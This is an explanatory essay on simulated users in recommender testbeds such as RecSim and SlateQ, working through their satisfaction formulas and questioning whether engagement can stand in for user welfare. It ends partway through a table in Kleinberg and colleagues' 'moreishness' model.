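# Simulated users in recommender testbeds and the premise that engagement equals welfare

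## What is a simulated user, and why test recommenders on one?

A simulated user is a computer program that stands in for a person in tests of a recommender system, the software that decides which videos, posts, songs or products a website shows each visitor. The program receives recommendations, picks one or none, and changes a little as a result, all according to formulas a researcher wrote beforehand. The best-known toolkit for building such users is Google's RecSim, which Ie, Hsu and colleagues introduced in *RECSIM* (2019).

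Most recommenders show several items at once, and the list a user gets at one step is called a slate. The recommender policy is the rule for picking each slate based on what the system has observed so far. To compare policies, a company needs a score, usually engagement, which means measured use such as clicks, watch time and return visits. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), the write-up of a workshop with staff from seven platforms, reports that most large platforms rank their feeds mainly by predicted engagement. Welfare, meaning how well a person's life goes, is not as easy to count as engagement, so the designers of simulated users need some way to get from engagement to welfare.

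Traditional recommenders are myopic, meaning that they maximise the user's next response, for instance by showing the item the user is most likely to click. Many researchers now use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward in total. This makes possible long-horizon policies, which may show a less clickable item now if that increases the total reward over the next hundred steps.

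### Why not use logs, or people?

Any large platform has years of records of what it showed people and what they clicked. It is hard to test a new policy on those records because they contain responses only to what the old policy showed.

The standard repair is reweighting. If the new policy would show some slate twice as often as the old one did, the analyst counts the recorded responses to that slate twice. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy case where this fails. Three items can be ranked in six orders. The old policy always showed the same order, and the new one would show it only one time in ten. The recorded responses therefore get a weight of 0.1, and calculating a weight for any other order would mean dividing by zero. In effect, this treats the missing orders as worth nothing, so it underrates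 the new policy. Large commercial systems often log data this way, since randomising over a huge catalogue is inefficient and risky. Tanaka and colleagues propose weighting by the chance that a user clicks an item, wherever it is ranked, which removes much of the error. But an item that the old policy never displayed has no clicks to reweight, and according to *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020), only a small percentage of a big film or music catalogue may have had any chance of display.

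This problem is worse for long-horizon policies, because after fifty steps under a new policy, a person may have tastes that nobody in the log had. *RecSim* (Mladenov and Hsu, 2019), the announcement of the toolkit, adds that logs omit many of the factors that influence choice. Even with timestamped data, it is hard to predict the long-run results of a very different policy.

The obvious alternative is to test the new policy on a random group of real people. Platforms do this constantly, and it provides the most trustworthy evidence available, but it is slow. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with experts from 15 platforms, puts the typical experiment at between three days and three months. Companies track the outcomes they care about by the quarter or the year. Short-term effects usually have the same direction as long-term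 ones, but not always. When Facebook removed some of the quality terms from the ranking for a random group, that group was more active after one month but less active after two years.

Live tests can also harm their subjects. Sigerson and colleagues cite an experiment in which Microsoft's search engine Bing deliberately served less relevant results; people worked harder at the same tasks and gradually came back less often. Well-intentioned experiments carry risks too. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment with a campaign meant to promote social good. The campaign made the platform more engaging, and the effect outlasted the campaign because the recommender had learned from the behaviour it caused. Anyone who suspects a policy of manipulation (influence that raises the recommender's score by changing users in ways they would not endorse)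 has a reason not to try it on people first. Researchers outside the industry mostly have no access to live tests anyway, as Buhayh, Canel and colleagues (2026) note in *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem*.

Tests on simulated users are quick and harm nobody. They also let researchers change users' preferences, which are just numbers in a simulation. No live experiment allows this. In *Simulations in Recommender Systems*, Bernardi, Batra and Bruscantini (2021), writing from the travel site Booking.com, point out that a company can vary its own recommendations and interface, but not its customers' preferences.

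### One step of the loop

A RecSim-style user starts with a hidden state, a set of numbers describing the user at that moment, which the recommender cannot read. These may include tastes, remaining free time and, often, a number the designers call satisfaction, which changes by a rule they wrote. A choice model gives the probability that the user picks each item on the slate, and further formulas produce the rest of the response, such as how long the user watches. A transition model then changes the hidden state.

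*RecSim NG* (Mladenov, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated user simple enough to follow by hand. The formulas below are from the paper, and the numbers are made up. Suppose there are two topics, cooking and politics, and the user's hidden taste is the point S = (1, 0), meaning some interest in cooking and none in politics. Each item has a position F in the same space and a quality q between −1 and 1.

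The simulator passes the available items to the recommender, along with whatever is observable about the user, but it withholds S. The policy returns a slate of three videos. The choice model then makes the probability of each one proportional to exp(−distance between F and S), so that nearer items are likelier:

| Video | Position F | Distance from S | Chance of choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baking clip | (2, 0) | 1 | 67% |
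| Satire on food prices | (1, 2) | 2 | 24% |
| Pastry masterclass | (4, 0) | 3 | 9% |

Quality plays no part yet, since the user discovers it only by watching. Say the random draw falls on the satire, and its quality is 0.5. The transition model is

new S = S + λ · q · (F − S) + noise,

where λ sets how impressionable the user is. With λ = 0.2 the taste moves a tenth of the way towards the satire, to (1, 0.2), give or take the noise. A quality of −0.5 would have pushed it the same distance the other way. The recommender receives the choice, updates its records, and the next step begins.

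If the same slate came up again, the user would now have a 29 percent chance of choosing the satire. This change in what a user wants, caused by what the recommender showed, is called a preference shift. Here it takes one line of arithmetic, and a long-horizon policy can exploit it. Mladenov and colleagues trained such a policy on simulated users much like this one, in a world where some topics have better items than others and better items hold users for longer. The policy's input was only the last 15 items consumed, and its score was total engagement over 100 steps. Showing high-quality topics to users who don't yet care for them can raise that score, because their interests drift toward those topics and the later engagement makes up for the early losses.

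Ie and colleagues write the whole process as a product of probabilities. Leaving aside the term for what the recommender gets to observe, each step contributes

p(slate | items, history) × p(choice | slate, state) × p(new state | old state, slate, choice).

The factor on the left is the recommender policy being tested. The simulation's designer writes the other two factors and must also supply a reward function, which turns the user's responses into the number that the policy is meant to maximise.

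### What RecSim was for

Ie and colleagues wanted RecSim to provide a controlled setting where a researcher can build in one aspect of user behaviour, leave out most others, and find out which algorithms handle it well. They wrote that they were not trying to build a "perfect" simulator and did not expect anyone to deploy a policy learned in it on a live service. They offered RecSim's sample environments as illustrations, and recommended them as benchmarks only to people studying the specific phenomena built into them.

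One of their case studies shows how simulated users can be useful. The users had fixed, hidden interests, and policies were scored by total clicks. When personal taste counted for more than item quality, a policy that experimented to learn what each user liked reached a click rate of 25.2 percent, against 17.6 percent for a policy that catered to the average user. When taste counted for less, the rates were almost equal, at 9.8 and 9.6 percent. Exploration therefore helped when taste drove choice. This is a finding about algorithms under a stated condition, and it is useful even if the simulated users are unrealistic.

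The stated aims are in some tension, however. Ie and colleagues also hoped that simulation would shorten the cycle of live experiments and spare real users some bad ones, which can happen only if something learned on simulated users carries over to real ones. *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020) takes what seems a fair middle position: success in simulation does not justify claiming success with real people, but a simulation can catch faults that would otherwise appear only after deployment.

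RecSim NG, the 2021 successor, can simulate content producers as well as users, and it lets the designer leave parameters open and estimate them from data. Mladenov and colleagues still saw it primarily as a tool for comparing methods under controlled conditions, though they thought it might also generate training data for live systems. In *Flexible, Scalable, Differentiable Simulation of Recommender Systems with RecSim NG*, Mladenov (2021) argued that only calibration to observed data can close the gap between simulation and reality. The same announcement describes running a model "in reverse", where an analyst takes real clicks and ratings, computes which hidden tastes and satisfaction most likely produced them, and uses the result to judge the quality of people's experience. This is a much bigger claim than any in the 2019 paper. The computation can only estimate satisfaction as the designers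 defined it, using the link to clicks that they assumed.

### Three ways to make a user

RecSim's sample users are hand-written, as are those of several other testbeds. RecoGym, a 2018 environment for online advertising, lets the designer configure how users respond but has no transition model for their state, so recommendations never change the users. In SMORES, which Buhayh and colleagues used to study what happens when people can switch between rival recommenders, a user considers leaving once a running utility score falls below 0.2. Anyone can read and dispute such a rule, but somebody must know the domain well enough to write it, as *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025) notes about rule-based users in conversational recommendation.

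Other designers fit their simulated users to records of real behaviour. Virtual-Taobao, for example, used neural networks to generate artificial shoppers for an online retail site, while MARS-Gym builds its events from a company's production logs and PyRecGym replays existing datasets. This approach relies less on the designer's guesses. But Bernardi and colleagues warn that simulators built on logs inherit the bias of whichever policy collected the data, which is part of the problem simulation was supposed to solve. A neural network is also harder to inspect than a written rule.

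The newest simulated users are language models playing the part of a user. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) retrains a recommender on such users' choices after every cycle, because a similar study on people would be hard to run, control or repeat. *RecoWorld* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a blueprint from Meta without experimental results, has the model go through a list and click, comment, share, like, watch, skip or leave. Before leaving, the model can state what was wrong with the list. Older simulated users could not produce reasons, although *Beyond Action Imitation* (2026) objects that developers still mostly optimise the new ones to copy actions. RecoWorld also still rewards engagement, using a measure such as total time spent, and Liu and colleagues take an uninterrupted session as a likely sign that the user is satisfied.

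A simulation's results can depend on the choice of measure. Allison Chaney and colleagues used a simulation to test whether recommenders make people's behaviour more alike than an ideal recommender with full knowledge of their tastes would. Winecoff, Sun and colleagues rebuilt that simulation in *Simulation as Experiment* (2021). The measure compared pairs of similar users. Chaney's group had paired users by the algorithm's current estimate of their tastes, while Winecoff's group at first paired them by their true tastes. Both definitions of similarity are reasonable, and they differ by one line of code among hundreds. Under Chaney's definition, every recommender made users more alike than the ideal one did, but under the other, two of the main algorithms made them less alike.

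Researchers can measure homogeneity by counting in the simulated behaviour. It is harder to tell whether a policy is good for its users, because the simulation's designers decide both how users change and which changes count as improvements. A high score shows that the policy met the designers' standard in their simulation, and it is unclear what else the test can show.

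## How does RecSim turn satisfaction into equations?

In RecSim, satisfaction is usually one number in the user's hidden state. The toolkit gives it no fixed meaning, so its meaning in a given simulation depends on the formulas that determine what raises or lowers it and how a high value changes the user's behavior. Google's researchers built two environments that treat satisfaction quite differently, and both are simple enough to check with a pocket calculator.

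### Where satisfaction enters

The earlier product of policy, choice model and transition model is the core of a longer formula. Ie and colleagues use it to give the probability of everything visible in a session, meaning the slates A, the user's choices c and the signals o that reach the recommender. Leaving aside some terms for the starting point, this is

p(o, c, A) = Σ ∏ p(Dₜ) × p(Aₜ | Dₜ, Hₜ₋₁) × p(cₜ | Aₜ, zₜ₋₁) × p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, Aₜ, cₜ) × p(oₜ | zₜ),

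where the product runs over the steps t and the sum over all possible sequences of hidden states z. The three middle factors are the familiar ones, with H standing for the whole visible history that the policy may use. The first factor adds the supply of available items D, and the last is the observation model, which produces whatever signals the recommender gets about the user's state.

The sum is needed because the recommender never observes z directly, and many hidden histories could produce the same clicks. If two designers gave their users completely different satisfaction variables, but the visible behaviour had the same probabilities under every policy, no recommender could distinguish the two kinds of user.

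The formula also contains no reward. A separate function normally computes the reward from the user's responses, and satisfaction is part of the user's state, so by default it isn't an input to that function. A designer who wants to score policies by satisfaction has to add it to the response or extract it from the simulation afterwards.

### Chocolate and kale

The toolkit's teaching example is an environment called Choc vs. Kale. RecSim's *Developing an Environment* (2019), a tutorial for programmers, builds it from scratch. Each item has a single property, its "kaleness" k, which ranges from 0 (pure chocolate) to 1 (pure kale). Kale is nutritious content that doesn't hold people's attention well. Chocolate is very engaging, but too much of it lowers satisfaction over time. The tutorial calls chocolate items "regretful", although the simulated user has no variable for regret.

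The user has a running tally called net kale exposure, n. After each item it becomes

new n = β · n + 2(k − 1/2) + noise.

The middle term is +1 for pure kale, −1 for pure chocolate and 0 for an item halfway between. The forgetting factor β, between 0 and 1, shrinks the old tally at every step. With β = 0.7, an item's contribution falls by about half after two more items. So n is a tally of what the user has consumed, with recent items counting most. Without noise, it stays within ±1/(1 − β), which is ±3.33 here.

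Satisfaction comes straight from this record:

satisfaction = 1 / (1 + e^(−τn)).

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A user with n = 0 has a satisfaction of 0.5, and the sensitivity τ determines how far a given diet moves satisfaction from that midpoint. The tutorial points out that each value of n corresponds to exactly one value of satisfaction, so the program needs to track only one of them. Satisfaction in this environment is therefore the recent diet expressed on another scale, and nothing else can affect it. The user has no interests that an item could match, and an excellent piece of chocolate lowers satisfaction as much as a poor one.

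The choice model makes the probability of picking an item proportional to e^(1−k), so a user is about 2.7 times as likely to pick pure chocolate as pure kale. If a slate contains two pure kale items and one pure chocolate item, the user picks the chocolate 58 percent of the time. The formula doesn't include the user's state, so a user with a satisfaction of 0.1 chooses the same way as one with 0.9, and the preference for chocolate never weakens with consumption. Clicks in this environment therefore provide no direct information about satisfaction.

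Watch time is where satisfaction finally makes a difference. The tutorial uses a log-normal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the watch time follows a bell curve. The centre of the curve lies at μc for pure chocolate, at a lower value μk for pure kale, and in between for mixed items. The tutorial's text describes expected engagement as proportional to satisfaction, but the formula it displays leaves satisfaction out. The accompanying code puts it back by multiplying the centre of the curve:

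mean of log watch time = satisfaction × (k · μk + (1 − k) · μc).

The discrepancy matters because, under the displayed formula, satisfaction would have no effect on the reward and chocolate would always come out ahead. In the code, satisfaction multiplies the logarithm of typical watch time, so doubling satisfaction squares the typical watch time. If μc is 5, the median for a chocolate item is 12 seconds at a satisfaction of 0.5 and 148 seconds at a satisfaction of 1. This implementation detail is also an assumption about how strongly satisfaction affects people's viewing.

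After each item, the recommender receives the click, the watch time and a noisy reading of the user's satisfaction. The reading makes its task easier than that of a real recommender, which would have to infer satisfaction from behaviour. Sessions have a fixed length, so dissatisfied users can't leave early. Their dissatisfaction can therefore penalise the recommender only by lowering watch time per item.

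Finally, the tutorial defines the reward as the total watch time of the items the user clicked. The stated aim is to find the mix of chocolate and kale that keeps the user engaged over a long period. Satisfaction therefore contributes to the reward only to the extent that satisfied users watch more.

### When does kale win?

A simplified version shows how the parts work together. Every slate contains one item, so the recommender decides what the user watches, and n has no noise. The bell curves for kale and chocolate have equal width, so the width multiplies average watch time by the same factor for both and cancels out when they are compared. The illustrative values are β = 0.7, μc = 5, μk = 4 and τ = 0.1, and the user starts at n = 0. One policy shows only pure kale and the other only pure chocolate.

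| Item | Size of n (+ for kale, − for chocolate) | Satisfaction, kale / chocolate | Median watch time in seconds, kale / chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 7.4 / 12.2 |
| 2nd | 1 | 0.52 / 0.48 | 8.2 / 10.8 |
| 3rd | 1.7 | 0.54 / 0.46 | 8.8 / 9.9 |
| 4th | 2.19 | 0.55 / 0.45 | 9.2 / 9.3 |
| 5th | 2.53 | 0.56 / 0.44 | 9.5 / 8.9 |
| 10th | 3.20 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 10.1 / 8.2 |
| Long run | 3.33 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 10.3 / 8.1 |

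At any given level of satisfaction, chocolate brings more immediate watch time than kale, so a myopic policy always shows chocolate. But from the fifth item on, an all-kale policy brings more watch time per item than an all-chocolate one. Its total catches up after about ten items, and its lead then keeps growing. The simulation illustrates the standard argument for long-horizon policies.

The result depends on τ, however. In the long run n settles at 1/(1 − β) under all-kale and at −1/(1 − β) under all-chocolate. Kale gets more watch time if its satisfaction times μk is greater than chocolate's satisfaction times μc. The logistic function has a convenient property here: its value at any x divided by its value at −x is exactly e^x. The ratio of the two satisfaction levels is therefore e^(τ/(1−β)), and kale wins on engagement exactly when

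τ > (1 − β) · ln(μc / μk).

With the values above, the threshold is 0.3 × ln 1.25, or about 0.067. Here is the long-run outcome on either side of it:

| Sensitivity τ | Mean log watch time, kale | Mean log watch time, chocolate | Satisfaction, kale / chocolate | Higher engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.17 | 2.29 | 0.54 / 0.46 | Chocolate |
| 0.1 | 2.33 | 2.09 | 0.58 / 0.42 | Kale |

If satisfaction is the score, kale is the better diet at every positive τ, since more kale always means a higher n. But at τ = 0.05 the user on chocolate watches more despite being less satisfied, so switching the user to kale would not help a policy maximise watch time, however long its horizon. Planning further ahead improves satisfaction only if dissatisfaction reduces watch time enough.

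The other parameters also change the threshold. A longer memory makes the effects of a bad diet build up further, so with β = 0.9 the threshold drops to 0.022. A bigger gap between the immediate appeal of chocolate and kale raises the threshold. None of these numbers comes from measuring anybody's satisfaction. The designer chooses the parameters and the quantity to score. Together these choices determine whether kale or chocolate is better, and a run with noise would only estimate that result.

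The exercise is still useful. The inequality shows that long-horizon optimisation doesn't always protect satisfaction, even in a model whose assumptions favour the idea. It also shows what to measure in real users, namely how much and how quickly they cut their watch time when they become less satisfied.

### How to learn from a user who changes slowly

Google researchers Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues (2019) had a different purpose for this environment. In *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments*, they wanted to know why reinforcement learning does badly when a hidden variable such as satisfaction changes slowly, and what might help.

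Their version has two kinds of item, and engagement is normally distributed with mean satisfaction × μ, so here average engagement is proportional to satisfaction. The reward is again engagement. They set β = 0.9, τ = 0.25, μ = 8 for chocolate and μ = 2 for kale. The same threshold formula gives 0.139, so kale should win in the long run. It does, with all-kale averaging 1.85 per step and all-chocolate 0.61.

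Neither policy is the best available, though. Mladenov and colleagues calculated the value of each action at every level of satisfaction and found that kale is better when satisfaction is low and chocolate is better above a certain level. For example, if the recommender endlessly repeats kale, kale, chocolate, average engagement is about 2.86 per step, about 50% higher than under all-kale. Average satisfaction is about 0.70, compared with 0.92 under all-kale. So even with parameters that favour kale, maximising engagement means repeatedly raising satisfaction with kale and then giving up some of it to show chocolate.

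The paper is mainly about how hard it is to learn such a policy. Reinforcement learning often works by estimating the value of each action, meaning the total future reward (with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step) if the recommender takes that action now and acts optimally afterwards. In this environment, the values of showing kale and showing chocolate are close at every level of satisfaction, because a single item hardly changes the user. When Mladenov and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to the satisfaction reading, the estimated values became practically indistinguishable except at the highest levels of satisfaction, and the resulting policies were extremely poor.

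Their main remedy is to make the recommender repeat each action for several steps. For a user at n = 0, one kale item raises satisfaction to 0.56 and one chocolate item lowers it to 0.44, a difference that noise easily hides. After five items of the same kind, satisfaction is 0.74 for kale and 0.26 for chocolate. This wider gap between the results of good and bad decisions lets the learning algorithm distinguish them more reliably.

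Commitment can also lower total value, because the recommender can't switch when the user's state makes another action better. Mladenov and colleagues prove that repeating each action k times loses at most 2kL/(1 − γ) in total value, where L is the most that an action's value can change from one step to the next. With k = 5 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 1,000 times L, so it is reassuring only if the user changes very slowly.

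To test the idea, they trained ten policies for each setting, each on 30,000 simulated interactions, and then scored every policy on 100 fresh runs of 1,000 steps. With γ = 0.99, repeating actions nearly doubled performance. They also tried a more flexible method, which penalizes the recommender whenever it changes its action but still lets it respond to a sudden change if the stakes are high enough. This method brought smaller gains, and in the extended version of the paper Mladenov and colleagues add that policies with too large a penalty did worse than policies with none. They suspect that repetition also helps by producing better training data. Repetition helped by a similar amount in a further experiment, which replaced the two items with a continuous range of kaleness and offered seven items at a time.

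These results seem solid as findings about algorithms. They would be just as true if the hidden variable were called "trust" or "habit", and Mladenov and colleagues note that the principles apply to any system with a slow hidden state and noisy signals. For the same reason, the experiments give no evidence about satisfaction in people. The paper does cite some evidence for slow change. In one set of experiments, the quality and number of advertisements gradually altered people's tendency to click on them over months, and more varied recommendations on YouTube had a similarly slow and lasting effect on engagement. But both are measurements of engagement, and the researchers "hypothesize" that satisfaction lies behind them.

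The simulated user also changes much faster than the real users who motivated the work. Mladenov and colleagues estimate that a policy can influence a real user's state over 10,000 to 100,000 steps, whereas with β = 0.9, an item's effect on n halves in fewer than seven. This simplification is sensible for a first experiment, but it leaves open whether repeating an action five times would help much when users change so slowly.

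Mladenov and colleagues define the satisfaction variable as the user's overall satisfaction with the recommender, and they treat n as the user's learned perception of the system. This is considerably narrower than welfare. They describe chocolate as often low-quality content, for instance "manipulative, provocative or distracting", but the harm it does in the model is to reduce later engagement. The model was not meant to settle whether engagement can stand in for welfare.

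### SlateQ and the improvement of tastes

The user's tastes never change in the chocolate and kale environment, but they do in the one that Ie, Jain and colleagues built to test an algorithm called SlateQ (*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, 2019).

The algorithm deals with a problem of sheer numbers. With 20 kinds of item and three places on a slate there are already 1,140 possible slates, and a learner that treats each as a separate action has to find out the value of every one. SlateQ learns the long-run value of single items instead, and calculates the value of a slate as

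value of slate = Σ (chance that the user picks item i) × (long-run value of item i).

This works if the user picks at most one item and only the chosen item affects what happens next. The chances come from the choice model, which the recommender must know or estimate.

The simulated world has 20 topics. Fourteen are low-quality, with average quality spread between −3 and 0, and six are high-quality, with averages between 0 and 3. Each user starts with a random interest in every topic, from −1 to 1. Users can see the topics in a slate but can't judge the quality, so they choose based on interest alone.

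Satisfaction with a consumed item is a weighted average:

satisfaction = (1 − α) × interest + α × quality.

Ie and colleagues set α to 1, which they call an extreme value. Interest then drops out of the equation, and satisfaction equals the item's quality. A user who loves a topic and a user who hates it therefore get equal satisfaction from the same video.

This satisfaction affects how long a session lasts. Each user starts with a budget of 200 units. Watching an item uses 4 units, minus a bonus of about 1.06 times satisfaction, so an item of quality 2 uses only 1.9 units, while an item of quality −2 uses 6.1. A user shown only the better items would watch about 106 before the session ended, compared with about 33 of the worse ones. The designers have thus assumed that good content makes people stay longer, and the reward is engagement over the whole session. Unlike the tutorial's environment,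 this one has no τ that could make low-quality content produce more engagement in the long run, so if two topics are equally likely to get a click, the better one always produces more.

Interests change as well. After a user consumes an item, interest in its topic moves up or down by a small random step. The chance of an upward step is (1 + interest)/2, so a user with an interest of 0.5 has a 75 percent chance of becoming more interested. For an interest of −0.5 the chance is 25 percent. Existing likes and dislikes therefore tend to grow stronger, and the more so the stronger they already are. (The printed formula for the size of the step has a sign that contradicts this. Read literally, it would usually weaken a positive interest. The description in words presumably gives the intended rule.)

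This update doesn't depend on a video's quality. A user who watches five bad videos on a topic they like will probably end up liking the topic more, exactly as if the videos had been excellent. This differs from the RecSim NG example, where a bad item pushed the user's taste away from it. So satisfaction affects how long SlateQ's users stay, but not what they want. The rule also limits a recommender's ability to develop new tastes in users, because showing someone a good topic they dislike will more often deepen the dislike than reduce it.

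Ie and colleagues openly want the policy to influence what users are interested in. They made the users' interests fully visible to the recommender so they could focus on how their methods "learn to influence user interests", and they describe a trade-off between nudging interests toward better topics and the short-term loss from doing so. In the RecSim paper, they summarise the result by saying that users may start out interested in low-quality topics, but their interests shift to higher-quality ones if the recommender works out which topics are worth more in the long run.

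This is a preference shift, and the environment scores it as a success because it leads to topics with a high quality number, which lead to longer sessions. The score doesn't depend on whether users would welcome the change, and the simulated users have no variable from which anyone could work that out. Quality here means how attractive an item is to the average user, apart from its topic. It doesn't measure nutrition, as kaleness does. If the designers had given the high numbers to celebrity gossip and the low ones to astronomy, the same algorithm would have steered people from astronomy to gossip and produced the same gain.

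Many people would be happy to see their taste in videos improve, and a simulation has to assume something. But the assumption is easy to overlook, because "higher quality" sounds like a finding about the items when it is a number the designers assigned.

How large was the gain? Ie and colleagues tested each policy on 5,000 simulated users.

| Policy | Average engagement per session | Average quality |
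|---|---|---|
| Random slates | 159.2 | −0.59 |
| Myopic | 166.3 | −0.54 |
| Best long-horizon policy | 174.6 | −0.31 |

The best long-horizon policy got 5 percent more engagement than the myopic one, and average quality rose, although it was still below zero. A long-horizon policy can benefit from good items in two ways. They use up less of the time budget immediately, and they may also shift the user's preferences by strengthening interest in a good topic, which leads the user to choose more items on that topic later. The tables report engagement and quality but not how far interests moved, so they don't show how much of the gain came from changed tastes. An easy way to separate the two effects would be to repeat the experiment with frozen interests.

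In another comparison, the policy that got more engagement recommended slightly worse items. Ie and colleagues compared a simple version of SlateQ with the brute-force method that treats every slate as a separate action. The brute-force policy's recommendations had an average quality of −0.51, against −0.53 for SlateQ, but it got less engagement, 164.2 against 170.7. Ie and colleagues thought it failed to strike an appropriate balance between quality and user interest, which is a fair judgement if engagement is the goal. But the brute-force policy would rank higher if the policies were scored by the quality of what they recommended, which in this environment is the same as the satisfaction it would give.

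Ie and colleagues also tested whether SlateQ depends on having the right choice model. They simulated users who, contrary to the algorithm's assumptions, looked through the slate from top to bottom with declining attention. The long-horizon policies still did better than the myopic one, by 167.6 to 163.6 in the best case. This is a useful test, but it varies how users choose while keeping the rule that satisfied users stay longer. Steering users toward quality increases long-run reward because of that rule.

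The researchers then tested a version of SlateQ on a small fraction of YouTube users for three weeks. The existing system ranked videos partly by the immediate engagement expected from each one, and the new version replaced that estimate with expected long-term engagement. Ie and colleagues trained the live version on YouTube's own data, so only the algorithm and the prediction that looking further ahead increases engagement carried over from the simulation. As predicted, users in the test group had sessions with significantly more engagement time than those in the control group. The trial measured engagement, so it did not test the simulation's other assumptions, that longer sessions reflect greater satisfaction and that the tastes a long-horizon policy cultivates are better ones.

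## Why is engagement taken for welfare, and where does the premise fail?

Concluding from the YouTube trial of SlateQ that viewers benefited requires a premise that links watching to welfare. Researchers rely on the same premise whenever they score simulated policies by clicks or watch time and then describe the winner as better for users. There are good arguments for this premise.

### The case for engagement

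The main argument for treating engagement as welfare is what economists call revealed preference. When people are free to do something else, their choices show what they prefer. Anyone who watches another video could have closed the app instead. People also usually know their own interests better than a company does. The argument has some moral force too, because the alternative seems to be letting somebody else decide what is good for viewers.

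Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, criticise the premise but first show when it would be reasonable. In their example, a viewer considers after each item whether to continue. An item is worth v to this viewer on average, and the same time spent elsewhere would be worth W. The viewer visits only if v is at least W, and each item brings an average net gain of v − W until the viewer has had enough. As long as v stays the same, a longer session means a larger total gain.

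A separate argument is that engagement over months should track what people get out of an app, because those who keep regretting their visits will presumably stop coming, even if they may be misled for an evening. In *Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems*, Mladenov, Creager and colleagues (2020) explicitly assume that, over long horizons, a recommender gets the most engagement by maximising its users' utility. At Google, Xu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, looked for patterns of behaviour that predict whether someone will visit more often five months later, then rewarded a recommender for producing them. They present return visits as one aspect of a good long-term experience, and say researchers are still working out how to define such an experience.

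Finally, platforms can measure engagement for every user immediately and at almost no cost, but they have little or no data on how much good a session did. Kleinberg and colleagues assume throughout their analysis that the platform wants only to benefit its users. They point out that even an altruistic outsider who wrote a browser plug-in to re-rank a feed purely for the user's benefit would have only the user's behaviour to go on. So the premise is more than an excuse for profit-seeking.

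There is also some evidence that recommendations chosen this way help people. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, in which personalised rankings produced substantial gains in consumer surplus over a uniform bestseller list, though the gains were uneven. Consumer surplus is the difference between what a purchase is worth to people and what they pay. But economists normally infer that worth from people's choices, so the finding already relies on revealed preference.

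### Three versions of the premise

People who defend engagement may be making any of three claims. The identity claim is that engagement is welfare, so an extra minute of watching is a gain by definition. The evidence claim is weaker and treats engagement as a sign of welfare that may be reliable on one platform and misleading on another. The long-run claim is that engagement over months is better evidence of welfare than engagement over minutes, which could be true even if both are poor evidence.

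Hardly anyone openly defends the claim that engagement equals welfare, but it is easy to build into a simulation. The 2020 paper by Mladenov and colleagues shows how this can happen. Their recommender matches each user's query with a content provider, and the user gets a reward that reflects how well the two fit. A user's utility is a function of the sequence of rewards, such as their sum or a discounted sum in which the tenth good match adds less than the first. The aim is to maximise the long-run average of social welfare, which is the total utility of all users.

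The paper's main point is that giving every user their best match can reduce total reward over time, because providers leave if too few people visit them. One example has six users and three providers, and each provider needs two visitors per period to stay. A myopic policy gives every user their best match, which leaves one provider with a single visitor. Total reward is 10.2 in the first period (with the example's small free quantity set to 0.1). That provider then leaves, its visitor gets nothing from the others, and the total stays at 8.2 from then on. A policy that sends two users to a slightly worse match, at a loss of only 0.2 each, keeps all three providers and yields 9.8 every period.

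Mladenov and colleagues then ran larger versions in RecSim. With artificial users whose interests cluster around popular topics, their method raised average welfare from −5.68 to −3.40, where 0 would be a perfect match for everyone. The result is useful for deciding how a platform should treat niche providers. But in the runs based on real data, the researchers computed the fit between users and providers from records of who had engaged with which films and who followed whom on Twitter. "Social welfare" in those runs is therefore a total of affinities learned from engagement. If people in the original data regretted what they watched, that viewing would still raise the welfare score.

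Their assumption about retention also supports less than it seems to. It is that users will engage as much as possible if they are as well off as possible. To justify optimising engagement, a platform needs the converse, that whatever brings the most engagement also leaves users best off. The converse would fail if another policy brought just as much engagement while leaving users worse off. Since no real platform reaches maximum engagement, it also matters whether ordinary increases in engagement are increases in utility.

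The long-run claim has better support, at least as a claim about behaviour. In *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, a study at Spotify, Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2024) found that the podcasts people are most likely to try are often not the ones they stick with. When the recommender was optimized for lasting listening habits, the affected users' listening time from recommendations rose by 81 percent over 60 days. So short-run engagement can be a bad guide even to long-run engagement. Maystre and colleagues also hypothesize that recommendations contribute to long-term satisfaction by forming such habits. But they measured listening time, which doesn't show whether people are glad of their habits or would like to break them.

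### A user with two minds

Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform to a host at a party who notices that a guest has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips and wonders whether to refill it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away, even while still eating. A well-meaning host who goes by behaviour alone will refill it either way.

Kleinberg and colleagues model the user as two decision-makers, an impulsive self and a reflective self. With probability p, which they call the "moreishness" of the content, the item just consumed appeals to the impulsive self and the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it, but it can leave only after an item that doesn't appeal to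 the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues count the reflective self's preferences as the user's actual ones.

A visit therefore has two phases. The wanted part lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average and yields v − W per item. The unwanted part lasts p/(1 − p) items and costs W per item, because the user could be doing something else. Adding them up gives

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

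utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W · p/(1 − p).

If the utility would be negative, the reflective self foresees this and doesn't visit at all.

Suppose v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5. The user then wants two items on average and gains 2 from each. Now let the platform make its content more moreish without changing anything else:

| Moreishness p | Average session (items) | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
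| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
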